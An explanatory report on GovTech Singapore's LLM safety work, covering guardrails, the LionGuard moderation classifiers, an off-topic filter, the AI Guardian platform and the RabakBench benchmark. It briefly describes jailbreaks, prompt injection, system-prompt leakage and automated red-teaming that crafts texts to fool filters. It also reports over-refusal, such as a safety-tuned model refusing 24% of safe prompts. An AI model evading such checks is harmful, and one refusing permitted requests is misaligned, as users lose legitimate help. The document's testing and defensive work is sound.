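# GovTech Singapore's responsible AI and LLM safety work

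## GovTech and Singapore's other AI safety bodies

The Government Technology Agency, or GovTech, builds digital services for Singapore's public sector. It also makes safety tools for the government's applications of large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that are trained on text and answer prompts in ordinary language. Its Responsible AI team writes filters that catch harmful text, tests applications before launch, and publishes guidance for developers. Much of the work is open, and outsiders can download several of the filters from GovTech's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

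The government formed GovTech in 2016 by restructuring the Info-communications Development Authority, according to OpenGov Asia. GovTech's chief executive is Goh Wei Boon. Its *Our team* page, as updated in October 2026, lists Chng Kai Fong, a permanent secretary at the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), as chairman. GovTech's AI Practice department sets standards for AI projects and trains people to run them, according to *Head, AI Practice*, a 2026 GovTech job advertisement.

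The Responsible AI team belongs to the AI Practice. Another GovTech job advertisement, *Data Scientist, Responsible AI (AI Practice)*, describes the team's work as testing LLMs, building filters and advising policymakers on what is technically feasible. GovTech's *What is Responsible AI?* (2025) names the team's leader only as Jessica. The technical lead is Shaun Khoo, who has also been Assistant Head of the whole department since January 2026. Khoo previously worked at MDDI developing AI governance for the public sector, so the team has a personal connection to the people who write the government's AI rules.

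The team's users are developers in public agencies and, through them, the officers and citizens who use what those developers build.

### Who does what

Several Singaporean bodies work on AI safety, and they share tools, staff time and sometimes names.

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) writes national frameworks and testing guidance. It also regulates its industry and administers licences, according to its web page for the *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* is voluntary guidance. The kit covers five risks, listed in AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* as hallucination, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leakage and adversarial prompts.

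The oldest of the national frameworks came from the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), Singapore's privacy authority. PDPC's *Model AI Governance Framework* (2019) grew out of an effort to give industry one set of definitions and principles for responsible AI, on the theory that companies adopt a technology faster when they know what officials expect of them. In the second edition PDPC added robustness, reproducibility and auditability. A one-page summary, PDPC's *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations* (2020), reduces the framework to four areas:

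- internal governance, meaning clear roles, procedures and staff training
- how much a human should be involved in a decision that AI supports
- the management of data and models, including bias
- communication with the people affected

All of this is advice to organisations. It contains no software.

IMDA and PDPC then built AI Verify, a testing framework with a software toolkit. IMDA's *AI Verify Testing Framework* sets out eleven principles that companies can use to assess a system. The AI Verify Foundation offers the tools to companies. Its *Where is your organisation on your responsible AI journey* (2024) directs those with traditional AI models to the AI Verify toolkit, which runs technical tests for fairness, explainability and robustness. The Foundation has a separate toolkit, Project Moonshot, for LLM applications.

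The Singapore AI Safety Institute is an additional title for the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre hosted by Nanyang Technological University (NTU). The centre opened in June 2022, according to IMDA's *About Trust Technologies*, and IMDA made it the national safety institute on 22 May 2024, according to NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). The institute's *About Us* describes its mandate as driving the country's AI evaluation and testing work and helping close gaps in global AI safety science. IMDA remains responsible for baseline policy and relations with foreign institutes.

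AI Singapore, a national initiative, makes SEA-LION, a language model trained on data from Southeast Asia. It supplies models, while the other bodies supply rules or tests. GovTech's AI Practice has published a safety-tuned version of one SEA-LION model.

GovTech's role is therefore to build tools and run them for agencies; it is neither the regulator nor the safety institute. GovTech and the institute are both interested in multilingual testing, but the institute studies testing methods with counterparts abroad, while GovTech has particular chatbots to protect. Even within government, GovTech's team does not set policy. The overview of its guide for developers, the *Responsible AI Playbook*, refers readers to MDDI's circulars for rules on LLM systems and to the Cyber Security Agency (CSA) for security guidance.

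### Six principles and a playbook

GovTech works from six principles:

- **Safety:** developing and using AI should not cause negative consequences.
- **Fairness:** outputs should be free of bias and discrimination.
- **Robustness:** systems should perform reliably and as intended.
- **Security and privacy:** citizens' sensitive data needs protection.
- **Explainability:** people affected by a decision should be able to understand it.
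- **Transparency:** outsiders should be able to trace how a system behaves and how its makers designed it.

All six of GovTech's principles have counterparts among AI Verify's eleven. GovTech's list omits accountability, human agency and oversight, and inclusive growth, among others. A plausible reason is that nobody can test for inclusive growth the way an engineer can test for robustness. GovTech instead covers human oversight with a standing rule that AI may support but not replace an officer's judgment on a matter affecting a citizen.

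Principles this broad don't tell developers what to do day to day. GovTech wrote the Playbook to offer that practical guidance, and it is explicitly meant for government developers who are eager to launch something but worried about the risks. GovTech asks them to identify the risks and remedies at each stage of their application's life cycle, then test the application's outputs and install guardrails. Developers who get stuck can consult the AI Practice.

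In benchmarking, a developer runs a fixed set of prompts and counts the failures. In red-teaming, a person or a program searches for inputs that make the system fail, for instance by rewording a refused request until the application complies. Developers can compare benchmark results across versions, but a benchmark only finds the kinds of failure its writers anticipated. Red-teaming finds new failures, though it can't show that none remain. Project Moonshot does both, and Singapore Law Watch's *S'pore rolls out new toolkit to test gen AI safety* credits GovTech with a component that detects vulgar Singlish terms. GovTech also runs its own platform for public agencies, AI Guardian. GovTech's *Governing AI Responsibly* (2026) describes its two parts as Litmus, for tests before launch, and Sentinel, for guardrails.

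A guardrail is a separate check on the text entering or leaving an LLM application. GovTech's *Overview of Guardrails*, a chapter of the Playbook, covers seven kinds and suggests methods for most of them. The "system prompt" in the table means the developer's standing instructions to the LLM.

| Guardrail | What it catches | What developers can use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content moderation | Hateful, sexual, violent or otherwise harmful text | A general filter, or LionGuard for Singaporean language |
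| Personal data | Names, addresses, phone numbers | Cloak (GovTech's internal detector), the open-source tool Presidio, or simple pattern matching |
| Jailbreaks and prompt injection | Attempts to override the application's rules | PromptGuard, a small detection model; structured forms in place of free text |
| Off-topic | Questions outside the application's purpose | GovTech's own model, which judges a question against the system prompt |
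| System-prompt leakage | The hidden instructions turning up in an answer | Checks for overlapping words or similar meaning |
| Hallucination | Claims that the source material does not support | Comparison with the sources, citation checks |
| Relevance | Answers that miss what the user wanted | Criteria only, no method yet |

Here the principles become specific tasks. Protecting privacy means running a detector on text before it reaches an outside company's model, and security involves smaller decisions, such as checking that what a user pastes into a résumé box is a résumé.

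The coverage is uneven, though. GovTech marks the last three rows, including hallucination, as under development. For a chatbot that explains benefits, a confident wrong answer is arguably more dangerous than a rude one. When GovTech matches its tools to its principles, it assigns the Playbook and the current version of LionGuard to safety and fairness, and AI Guardian to robustness and security. It assigns no tool to explainability or transparency. The Playbook is meant to explain interpretability as a concept, but GovTech mostly leaves explainability to the design of each system.

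### How a guardrail works

In another chapter of the Playbook, GovTech uses the example of a public chatbot that explains healthcare financing schemes but must not give medical advice. An input guardrail checks each message from a citizen and can block it before it reaches the LLM. If the message passes, the LLM writes an answer, and an output guardrail checks the answer before the citizen sees it.

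GovTech argues, mostly for practical reasons, for adding a separate safety filter to LLM applications, even though LLMs already have some safety behaviour from their training. The filter stays the same when a supplier changes the model underneath an application. Developers can also test the filter alone, and replace either the filter or the model without changing the other.

The simplest guardrail is a list of forbidden words. It misses harmful text that uses none of those words, and it can't distinguish an insult from a question about one. Newer guardrails use a moderation classifier, a model that scores text for kinds of harm such as hate, sexual content or self-harm.

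Many classifiers work in two steps. An embedding model first converts the text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A much smaller classifier then takes those numbers as input. In the simplest design, it multiplies each number by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results to get a score. Nearly all the knowledge of language is in the embedding model, so if that model has never learned what a word means, the classifier gets little information about it.

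The developer decides how the application responds to each score. In GovTech's example, scores run from 0 to 1, and an application might log texts scoring up to 0.33, warn the user about those up to 0.66, and block the rest. This works best when the scores are calibrated, meaning that about half of the texts scored at 0.5, for example, are harmful. GovTech warns that most machine learning models do not produce calibrated scores by default.

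### Why standard English is not enough

Singlish is Singapore's English-based creole, which draws on Hokkien and other Chinese varieties, Malay and Tamil. One sentence can mix several of them. *LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024), the paper on the team's first moderation classifier, quotes a comment from a local web forum that includes the words "if ceca, best to diam diam ah if not tio hoot by sinkies".

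The comment threatens Indian nationals with violence from Singaporeans if they don't keep quiet. "Ceca" is a slur for Indian nationals, taken from the initials of the Comprehensive Economic Cooperation Agreement, a trade deal between Singapore and India. "Sinkies" are Singaporeans, "diam" is Malay for quiet, and "tio hoot" is Hokkien for getting beaten up. A filter trained on standard English may detect only an acronym and the English word "hoot", and miss the threat.

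Foo and Khoo examined a few errors made by three widely used filters: OpenAI's Moderation API, Perspective API from Google's Jigsaw unit, and Meta's LlamaGuard. The filters made mistakes on local terms such as "ceca" and did better when the offensive words were ordinary English. A few examples can't show how common the problem is. Measuring that requires counting errors across a large set of texts, which can be done in more than one way.

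### Measuring a filter

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are truly unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe texts that get flagged. A stricter filter flags more texts, which raises recall but usually lowers precision. GovTech suggests choosing the balance by application, leaning towards recall in healthcare and towards precision in customer service, where false alarms annoy people.

Foo and Khoo tested OpenAI's filter and LionGuard on Singlish text with the threshold at 0.5. OpenAI's filter had a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.56, while LionGuard had a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 0.81. If those rates held for 1,000 comments, 60 of them unsafe, OpenAI's filter would catch about 34 of the unsafe comments and raise about 12 false alarms, while LionGuard would catch about 49 and raise about 28. OpenAI's filter was usually right when it flagged a comment, but it missed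 a lot of abuse, as one would expect of a general filter that doesn't recognise local words.

The F1 score combines the two measures into one number, their harmonic mean, given here on a scale of 0 to 100:

F1 = 100 × 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is about 64 for OpenAI's filter and 71 for LionGuard. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low when either is low. A filter that flagged all 1,000 comments would have 100% recall but only 6% precision. Its F1 would be about 11, while an ordinary average would be 53.

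Accuracy, the share of all texts that a filter classifies correctly, is a poor guide when harmful texts are rare. A filter that never flags anything would classify 940 of those 1,000 comments correctly, an accuracy of 94%. This weakens GovTech's argument in the Playbook that if a guardrail detects indecent language with 95% accuracy, the whole system is at least 95% safe. The argument holds in a narrow sense, since at most 5% of all texts could be both indecent and missed. But the filter could still miss nearly all the indecent texts, and deliberate attackers will send mostly those.

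F1 also depends on where the developer sets the threshold. PR-AUC avoids this by measuring the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every threshold. A perfect filter scores 1. A filter that assigns scores at random gets roughly the share of texts that are unsafe, which was below 0.1 in Foo and Khoo's data, so a PR-AUC of 0.5 there is far better than chance. Foo and Khoo chose the measure because unsafe texts were scarce.

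All these measures describe one filter at a time, but GovTech recommends using several, following what safety engineers call the Swiss cheese model, in which each layer has gaps that the next should cover. It suggests favouring precision in each filter and relying on the combination for recall. Two filters that each catch 60% of unsafe texts would together catch 84% if their misses were unrelated. However, two filters trained on standard English will tend to miss the same Singlish threats, so combining them does little to catch those threats.

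## LionGuard, a filter for Singapore's languages, 2024 to 2025

GovTech trained its own classifier on Singaporean text to catch the Singlish threats that general filters miss. It had to create the training data first.

Foo and Khoo collected about 8.9 million comments posted between 2020 and 2023 on three Singaporean Reddit forums and Eat-Drink-Man-Woman, a section of the HardwareZone forum with a reputation for misogyny and xenophobia. Only a small minority of the comments were unsafe, partly because moderators often delete the worst ones, so a random sample would have contained very little abuse. Foo and Khoo therefore selected whole threads that discussed controversial topics or contained offensive words, which gave them about 400,000 comments, and drew 69,000 at random from those. They added another 69,000 from the rest of the collection for variety, making 138,000 in all.

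LionGuard uses seven categories of harm: hateful, harassing, sexual, violent and toxic content, encouragement of self-harm, and encouragement of public harm such as organised crime. "Toxic" covers anything rude or profane. The list draws on the categories in OpenAI's, Jigsaw's and Meta's filters and on Singapore's codes of practice for online content.

Foo and Khoo used LLMs to label the comments. The prompt included explanations of offensive Singlish slang and labelled examples, and the LLMs had to answer yes or no for each category and give a reason. Foo and Khoo tested four LLMs on 200 deliberately difficult comments that the team had labelled itself. They dropped Meta's Llama 2, which labelled nearly all of them unsafe, and kept GPT-3.5-turbo, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. They trained the basic safe-or-unsafe classifier only on comments that all three LLMs labelled the same way, which left 99,597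 comments, or 72%. Accepting a two-to-one majority would have kept more, but those labels were less accurate on the team's 200 comments. Only 8,375 comments were labelled unsafe, and 7,295 of those were toxic. The self-harm category had 82 examples.

Foo and Khoo then paired several embedding models with three kinds of classifier. The best pair was BGE Large, a general-purpose open embedding model, with a ridge classifier, which is a weighted sum with a penalty on large weights to limit fitting to quirks of the training data. The choice of embedding model affected the results much more than the choice of classifier. With BGE Large, the PR-AUC ranged only from 0.792 to 0.819 across the three classifiers. With the ridge classifier, SingBERT, which its maker had adapted to Singlish, reached 0.194, and HateBERT, adapted to abusive English, reached 0.083, about what random scores would get. Foo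 and Khoo suspect that the size of the embedding model and the type of pre-training explain the difference.

### LionGuard against the general filters

On comments held back from training, LionGuard had a PR-AUC of 0.819, compared with 0.675 for OpenAI's Moderation API, 0.588 for Perspective API and 0.459 for LlamaGuard. At a threshold of 0.5, for every 100 unsafe comments, LionGuard catches 81 and raises about 48 false alarms, while OpenAI's filter catches 56 and raises about 20. For most public chatbots, catching 25 more unsafe comments seems worth 28 more false alarms.

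Part of the gap comes from differing definitions, though. OpenAI's filter has no category for rudeness or profanity, and 87% of the comments labelled unsafe in LionGuard's data are labelled toxic. OpenAI's filter would miss some of these even if it handled Singlish perfectly. Perspective is a fairer comparison because it scores toxicity and profanity. On the toxic category alone, LionGuard had a PR-AUC of 0.827, compared with 0.342 for Perspective. Scores for the rare categories are unreliable. The test set contains 15% of the data, so the self-harm result rests on roughly a dozen positive examples.

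These scores all measure agreement with three LLMs, so they are only as reliable as the LLMs' labels. To check the labels, Foo and Khoo hired 95 crowd workers who understood Singlish and had three of them label each of 11,997 comments. All three gave the same safe-or-unsafe answer only 52.9% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if each had tossed a coin.

The human and LLM labels matched in 94.1% of the comments on which all three workers agreed with each other and all three LLMs agreed with each other. These were the easy cases, 3,332 comments or 28% of the total. Most forum comments are also harmless, so a labeller that called everything safe might have matched the workers fairly often. Foo and Khoo leave the accuracy of LLM labels on contested comments to future work, yet they conclude that LLMs can label more accurately and consistently than crowd workers. The claim about consistency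 is plausible, but accuracy is harder to establish when people disagree on the right answer.

The first LionGuard compared less well with OpenAI's filter in later tests. In *LIONGUARD 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested version 1.1 on three sets of Singlish text: GovTech's own benchmark, RabakBench, and two hate speech sets, SGHateCheck and SGToxicGuard. It did worse than OpenAI's filter on all three, with F1 scores of 58.4 against 64.0 on RabakBench, 45.5 against 89.6 on SGHateCheck, and 24.2 against 77.3 on SGToxicGuard. Some of the decline is because OpenAI had upgraded its filter since the original comparison. Still, the first LionGuard seems to have worked well mainly on forum comments like those in its training data.

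### Training the model instead

A developer can also train the LLM itself to refuse. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) did this with a version of SEA-LION that often complied with abusive Singlish prompts. They first trained it on GPT-4o's refusals of unsafe prompts and SEA-LION's own answers to safe ones. They then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes answers marked good more likely and answers marked bad less likely. A better-known method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), needs a good and a bad answer to the same prompt. The team had such pairs only for unsafe prompts, where the good answer was always a refusal. With DPO as the second step, the model refused 24% of safe prompts, compared with 1% with KTO.

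With KTO, refusals of unsafe prompts rose from 9.3% to 99.6%, and unsafe replies fell from 50.5% to 8.7%. Lim and colleagues describe this as a 99% reduction in toxicity, but unsafe replies fell by 83%. The true reduction may be larger. The first LionGuard classified the replies, and these figures imply that at least 8.3% of them were both refusals and labelled unsafe. Most of those were probably harmless refusals flagged by mistake. However, the training applies to only one model, so an agency that changes models has to repeat it.

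### LionGuard 2

LionGuard 2 replaced the first version on AI Guardian in 2025, where agencies use it through Sentinel. It has six categories of harm: hate, insults, sexual content, violence, self-harm and other misconduct. All but insults and violence have two levels of severity. For hate, level 1 is a derogatory statement about a protected group and level 2 is a call for action or violence against it. For self-harm, level 1 is suicidal thoughts and level 2 is an attempt.

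The labelling instructions take their list of protected traits from Singapore's constitution and its fair-employment guidelines. The list includes race, religion, age, gender and disability, but not sexual orientation. Abuse aimed at gay people therefore counts as an insult, a category with no severity levels. The first LionGuard's definition of hate included such abuse. Agencies that want to treat it as hate can't use the hate score to identify it.

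The training set shrank to 26,207 texts. Of these, 20,333 are comments from local forums, 2,098 are local comments that GPT-4o-mini rewrote as requests to a chatbot, and 3,776 come from public English datasets. Tan and colleagues again used three LLMs to label the texts and discarded any text on which the three disagreed. This time they chose the LLMs by comparing six candidates with six human labellers. For each labeller, they checked whether an LLM agreed with the other five at least as well as that labeller did. Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku performed best.

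LionGuard 2 uses OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large to turn each text into an embedding of 3,072 numbers. The embedding model is frozen, so training changes only the classifier on top, a small neural network with 0.85 million parameters. The classifier is 3.2 megabytes and retrains in under two minutes without a graphics processor. It has two shared layers followed by seven output heads, one for each category and one for whether the text is safe or unsafe overall.

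A head with severity levels produces two probabilities:

p1 = P(level 1 or level 2)

p2 = P(level 2), where 0 ≤ p2 ≤ p1 ≤ 1

Any text at level 2 also breaches level 1, so p2 cannot exceed p1. Two unconnected classifiers could give a comment a higher chance of being hate speech than of being discriminatory at all. If p1 for hate is 0.7 and p2 is 0.2, the text has a 0.3 chance of containing no hate, a 0.5 chance of breaching only level 1, and a 0.2 chance of reaching level 2. Developers can use the two numbers separately, perhaps logging texts with a high p1 and blocking those with a high p2.

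The overall head can still contradict the category heads. It flagged 10% of RabakBench's Singlish texts as unsafe when no category passed the threshold, so a developer would get a warning without a reason. Tan and colleagues kept the separate head because it raised F1.

They also trained the same classifier on different datasets to see how the choice of data affected its performance. Local comments alone gave an average F1 of 80.3, public English datasets alone gave 45.3, and the two together gave 81.5. The final training set has more than five times as many local comments as English texts. If the comparison used similar proportions, quantity may explain some of the difference between the local and English results.

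Another of their experiments, however, also suggests that local data matters. LlamaGuard 3, a filter with 8 billion parameters, had an F1 of 55.2 on RabakBench's Singlish texts. After Tan and colleagues trained it further on about 31,000 Singlish sentences, it reached 89.8. LionGuard 2's design, which uses a small classifier, reached 85.8 in the same pilot. The two were about equal on the team's own test set, but training the larger model took 16 hours on a high-end graphics processor, against 60 seconds on an ordinary processor for the small classifier. The small classifier's main advantage is that it needs much less computing to train, which matters for a filter that needs regular retraining as slang changes.

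### Results by language

RabakBench has the same 1,341 texts in Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The F1 scores were:

| Filter | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 78.4 | 66.6 |
| LionGuard 1.1 | 58.4 | 57.1 | 70.7 | 69.1 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 64.0 | 69.7 | 66.1 | 7.4 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 69.6 | not supported | 21.1 | not supported |
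| Azure AI Content Safety | 66.0 | 67.0 | 66.2 | 48.7 |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 62.5 | 68.3 | 74.0 | 73.4 |
| LlamaGuard 4 | 60.6 | 54.6 | 65.2 | 73.0 |

The Chinese and Malay scores are swapped between two tables by Tan and colleagues, in both the preprint and the published version. Thian's *GovTech Singapore launches upgraded content guardrails for LLMs* gives 88 for Chinese and 78 for Malay. The other filters' scores in the RabakBench paper, *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025), also fit that order.

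LionGuard 2 leads clearly in Singlish and Chinese and narrowly in Malay. But about 77% of RabakBench's texts are unsafe, so a filter that flagged every text would have an F1 of about 87. LionGuard 2 is barely above that in two languages and below it in the other two. F1 on such a collection rewards a filter for flagging freely, though this doesn't mean that LionGuard 2 flags everything. The low scores are more informative. OpenAI's filter can't have caught much more than half of the unsafe Singlish texts, unless its flags were worse than random.

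The benchmark favours LionGuard 2 in two other ways. The three LLMs that labelled LionGuard 2's training data also labelled RabakBench. And about a fifth of the Singlish texts came from an automated search for examples that five older filters, including OpenAI's, Azure's and AWS's, misclassified, which puts those filters at a disadvantage. Chua and colleagues nonetheless report averages of about 82 across the four languages for two newer open filters, slightly above LionGuard 2's 80.

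Other tests support LionGuard 2's lead on local text. On the team's own test set, split from the training data by date, it had an F1 score of 77.0, compared with 57.1 for AWS, the best competitor. LionGuard 2 also scored above 92 on SGHateCheck and SGToxicGuard in Singlish, Chinese and Malay. When Tan and colleagues added misspellings, stray punctuation and random capitals to RabakBench's Singlish texts, LionGuard 2 lost 1.5 points, while OpenAI's filter lost nearly 12.

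The results on four general English benchmarks are mixed:

| Benchmark | LionGuard 2 | Best other filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100.0 | 98.0 (LlamaGuard 4) |
| SORRY-Bench | 73.7 | 62.5 (LlamaGuard 3) |
| BeaverTails | 73.7 | 76.4 (AWS) |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.5 | 82.2 (LlamaGuard 3) |

LionGuard 2 leads on SimpleSafetyTests and SORRY-Bench, which contain only unsafe prompts and so don't penalize a filter for flagging too much. It trails on the two benchmarks that also contain safe text. This fits the suspicion that some of its high scores come from flagging too much.

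Tan and colleagues also asked native speakers of Chinese, Malay and Tamil to write 391 test cases by hand, including tricky ones such as harmless requests with dangerous-sounding words and insults with substituted characters. The score here was a weighted F1, which averages the F1 for safe and unsafe cases in proportion to their numbers and so does penalise false alarms. LionGuard 2 came first in Chinese, with 85.0 to Azure's 82.6, and in Malay, with 81.4 to 73.1. Azure was slightly ahead over all three languages, at 74.2 to 72.7, because LionGuard 2 did so badly in Tamil. These results are better evidence than those from RabakBench because people wrote and labelled the cases, but only 82 of the cases were safe, which is few for measuring false alarms.

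### Tamil

LionGuard 2 classified only 40.7% of the native speakers' Tamil cases correctly, while flagging every case would have been correct for 66.7%. It doesn't have the top score on the Tamil part of RabakBench, SGHateCheck or SGToxicGuard either.

The training data contains almost no text wholly in Chinese, Malay or Tamil. LionGuard 2 relies on the embedding model to place a Malay insult near a similar Singlish one, so that what the classifier learned from Singlish also applies to Malay. This works much less well for Tamil, and every embedding model that Tan and colleagues tried had the same weakness.

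The LionGuard team tried to fill the gap in training data with machine translation, but this made the classifier worse at Tamil. A classifier trained on Singlish alone had an F1 of 50.9 on RabakBench's Tamil texts. Adding Malay and Tamil translations by GPT-4o-mini cut that to 23.1. After reading some of the translations, the team suspected that the LLM had softened the abuse or misunderstood it. They plan to look for better Tamil data. Until they find it, an agency with many Tamil-speaking users would need another filter or human review for that language.

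### Dependence on the embedding model

Much of LionGuard 2's success also comes from OpenAI's embeddings. When Tan and colleagues trained the same classifier on embeddings from Cohere's multilingual model, F1 on RabakBench's Singlish texts fell from 88.1 to 64.2. With BGE-M3, an open model, it fell to 51.9.

LionGuard 2 depends on a commercial embedding model from OpenAI, whereas the first LionGuard used an open one that anyone could download and keep. If OpenAI changes or withdraws the model, GovTech has to retrain and retest the classifier. A developer who hosts LionGuard 2 also has to send every text to OpenAI before the classifier can score it, which is awkward for messages that contain citizens' personal details.

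GovTech has since released two variants with other embeddings. According to its LionGuard demonstration page, LionGuard 2.1 uses Google's gemini-embedding-001, and LionGuard 2-lite uses embeddinggemma-300m, an open Google model. Version 2.1 gives developers a second supplier, but the text still goes to an outside company. The lite version avoids this because an agency can run both the embedding model and the classifier on its own machines. Its classifier is also smaller, with 259,000 parameters compared with 849,000 for each of the other two, according to GovTech's *LionGuard 2* page on Hugging Face. F1 changed so much when Tan and colleagues changed the embeddings that LionGuard 2's scores don't apply to either variant, so an agency should test a variant on its own users' messages before switching.

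## Red-teaming and testing government applications, 2024 to 2026

LionGuard screens for harmful text, but harmless requests can also cause problems for a government chatbot. A citizen might ask a healthcare policy chatbot to write Python code or to give medical advice that the agency never meant to offer. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) built a guardrail for these off-topic requests, described in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*.

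Whether a request is off-topic depends on the application. A question about knee surgery is fine for a health chatbot but odd for one about driving licences. Amazon and Microsoft sell topic filters, but GovTech found that these require each developer to define what counts as off-topic or supply examples, and nobody can list everything a chatbot shouldn't discuss. The system prompt already describes what the application is for, so GovTech's guardrail takes the system prompt and the user's message and estimates the probability that the message is irrelevant to the prompt. This lets one model serve many applications without retraining.

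### Training a guardrail before there are users

A new application has no users, so its developers have no record of off-topic requests to use as training data. The team therefore used GPT-4o to generate more than two million pairs of system prompts and user messages, about half of them off-topic. They varied the subject, style and length, and included edge cases such as very short messages and messages in several languages.

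They then trained two small models. One embeds the system prompt and the message separately before comparing them, while the other reads both as a single text. Either takes about 0.03 seconds per pair on a modest graphics processor. The results on 17,201 pairs held back from training were:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small model, texts read together | 0.99 | 0.99 | 99 |
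| Small model, texts embedded separately | 0.99 | 0.95 | 97 |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to classify the message | 0.95 | 0.99 | 97 |
| GPT-4o, instructed to refuse off-topic requests | 0.94 | 0.97 | 95 |
| Similarity of general-purpose embeddings | 0.97 | 0.42 | 59 |

Asking GPT-4o mini whether a message is off-topic works nearly as well as using the trained models. The main difference is that it raises more false alarms. Judging from these figures, GPT-4o mini wrongly flagged about 5% of the on-topic messages, compared with 1% for the best small model. If 50 out of 1,000 messages to a live chatbot were off-topic, GPT-4o mini would raise about 50 false alarms and the small model about 10.

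However, GPT-4o wrote both the training and test messages. The models did about as well on messages from three other LLMs, but these weren't from citizens either. Chua, Chan and Khoo warn that real use may differ. They also tested mainly in English, while the public may write in Singlish.

The team also paired harmful prompts from existing collections with randomly chosen system prompts. The model that separately embeds the two texts flagged 99% of the prompts from HarmBench, a standard collection, and 86% of a Singaporean set. The model that reads them together flagged 83% and 74%, despite its better score on the synthetic data. This is a fairly easy test, because a request for bomb-making instructions has nothing to do with most applications. If a student asks a physics tutoring application for the same instructions, the request is closer to the topic, and an off-topic filter may well let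 it through.

### One chatbot in AI Guardian

AI Guardian combines tests and guardrails like these in one place. Its testing tool, Litmus, which GovTech calls "Testing as a Service", sends adversarial prompts to an application to find weaknesses. For example, the developers of the chatbot that explains healthcare financing schemes can run it through Litmus and fix the weaknesses it finds before launch.

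After an application launches, Sentinel checks its live messages. Developers send text to Sentinel and get back scores from 0 to 1. GovTech's documentation lists LionGuard for inputs and outputs, and PromptGuard and the off-topic model for inputs. It lists two features as coming soon: a check for system-prompt leakage and a direct connection to Cloak, the personal-data detector.

If a citizen asks the healthcare chatbot for help with Python homework, the off-topic model might return 0.96 and LionGuard 0.02. The agency decides how to act on these scores. It could block off-topic requests that score above 0.9, set a lower threshold for self-harm, and tolerate a good deal of rudeness, since a person swearing about a hospital bill still needs an answer.

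Each check adds some delay. Tan and colleagues found that LionGuard 2 processes about 300 tokens, or pieces of words, per second on one ordinary processor. At that speed, a 100-word message would take a little under half a second, nearly all of it spent on the call to OpenAI's embedding model.

Sentinel's documentation describes a closed beta for public officers. Thian reports in *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development* that by April 2026, GovTech had built Sentinel into PlatformAI, the government's platform for making AI applications. Agencies that get a commercial LLM through PlatformAI now get the guardrails with it. This probably increases adoption more than a better F1 score would, because busy developers tend to keep whatever is already switched on.

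No public figures appear to exist on how many agencies use AI Guardian, or on how often Sentinel blocks harmless messages and misses harmful ones in live use. Thian's figure of more than 2,000 digital systems covers the whole government. GovTech's Hugging Face page shows a few hundred recent downloads each for LionGuard 2 and one of the off-topic models, but agencies that use Sentinel don't need to download either. The evidence on how well the guardrails work therefore comes from benchmarks.

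### How GovTech built RabakBench

RabakBench is GovTech's main benchmark for moderation filters. "Rabak" is a local word for extreme or intense. Chua and colleagues started with comments from Singaporean web forums and used templates to turn some of them into requests to a chatbot. The comments and the requests make up 1,048 of the 1,341 Singlish texts, in roughly equal numbers.

The other 293 texts came from automated red-teaming of five filters: the first LionGuard and those of OpenAI, AWS, Azure and Meta. One LLM wrote Singlish texts intended to make a filter misclassify them, either by flagging harmless texts or by missing harmful ones. A second LLM used the filter's result to suggest how to improve the next attempt. A person then removed texts that made no sense or didn't sound Singaporean.

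Harmless texts can be hard for filters to classify. Singaporeans may say they want to "jump down MRT track", meaning the metro line, when they are only frustrated. Chua and colleagues found that most filters treat the phrase as a serious sign of self-harm.

The three LLMs that labelled LionGuard 2's training data also labelled these texts, with each label decided by majority vote. The team had discarded training texts on which the LLMs disagreed, but RabakBench keeps such texts, which makes it a harder test with less certain labels.

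The team compared the LLMs' labels with the consensus of human labellers using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when two labellers agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 when they always agree. The three LLMs scored 0.72, 0.69 and 0.68, an average of 0.70. If chance would give 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.70 means the labellers agree 85% of the time. That is decent for a subject on which people often disagree, but the human reference set used to choose the LLMs had only 50 texts.

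The last step was translation into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, which brought the total to 5,364 examples. LLMs tend to soften abusive language when they translate it, so language professionals first agreed on 20 reference translations per language. GPT-4o mini then translated the rest, with the most relevant reference translations in its prompt. Each translation kept the label of its Singlish original.

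To check whether the translations kept the original meaning, the team compared the embeddings of the two texts. GPT-4o mini matched or beat the human translations in Chinese and Malay by this measure. In Tamil it scored 29.5, close to the human translators' 30.8, but both scores are too low for the measure to be very useful in Tamil. The low scores even for human translations may help explain LionGuard 2's poor results in Tamil, since it uses the same OpenAI embedding model.

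### General filters catch up

The revised RabakBench paper compares 13 filters. These F1 scores include the two best averages and the two worst:

| Filter | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 82.26 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 | 81.65 |
| WildGuard 7B | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 | 47.27 |
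| Perspective API | 37.8 | 50.5 | 24.3 | 1.0 | 28.40 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 | 21.54 |

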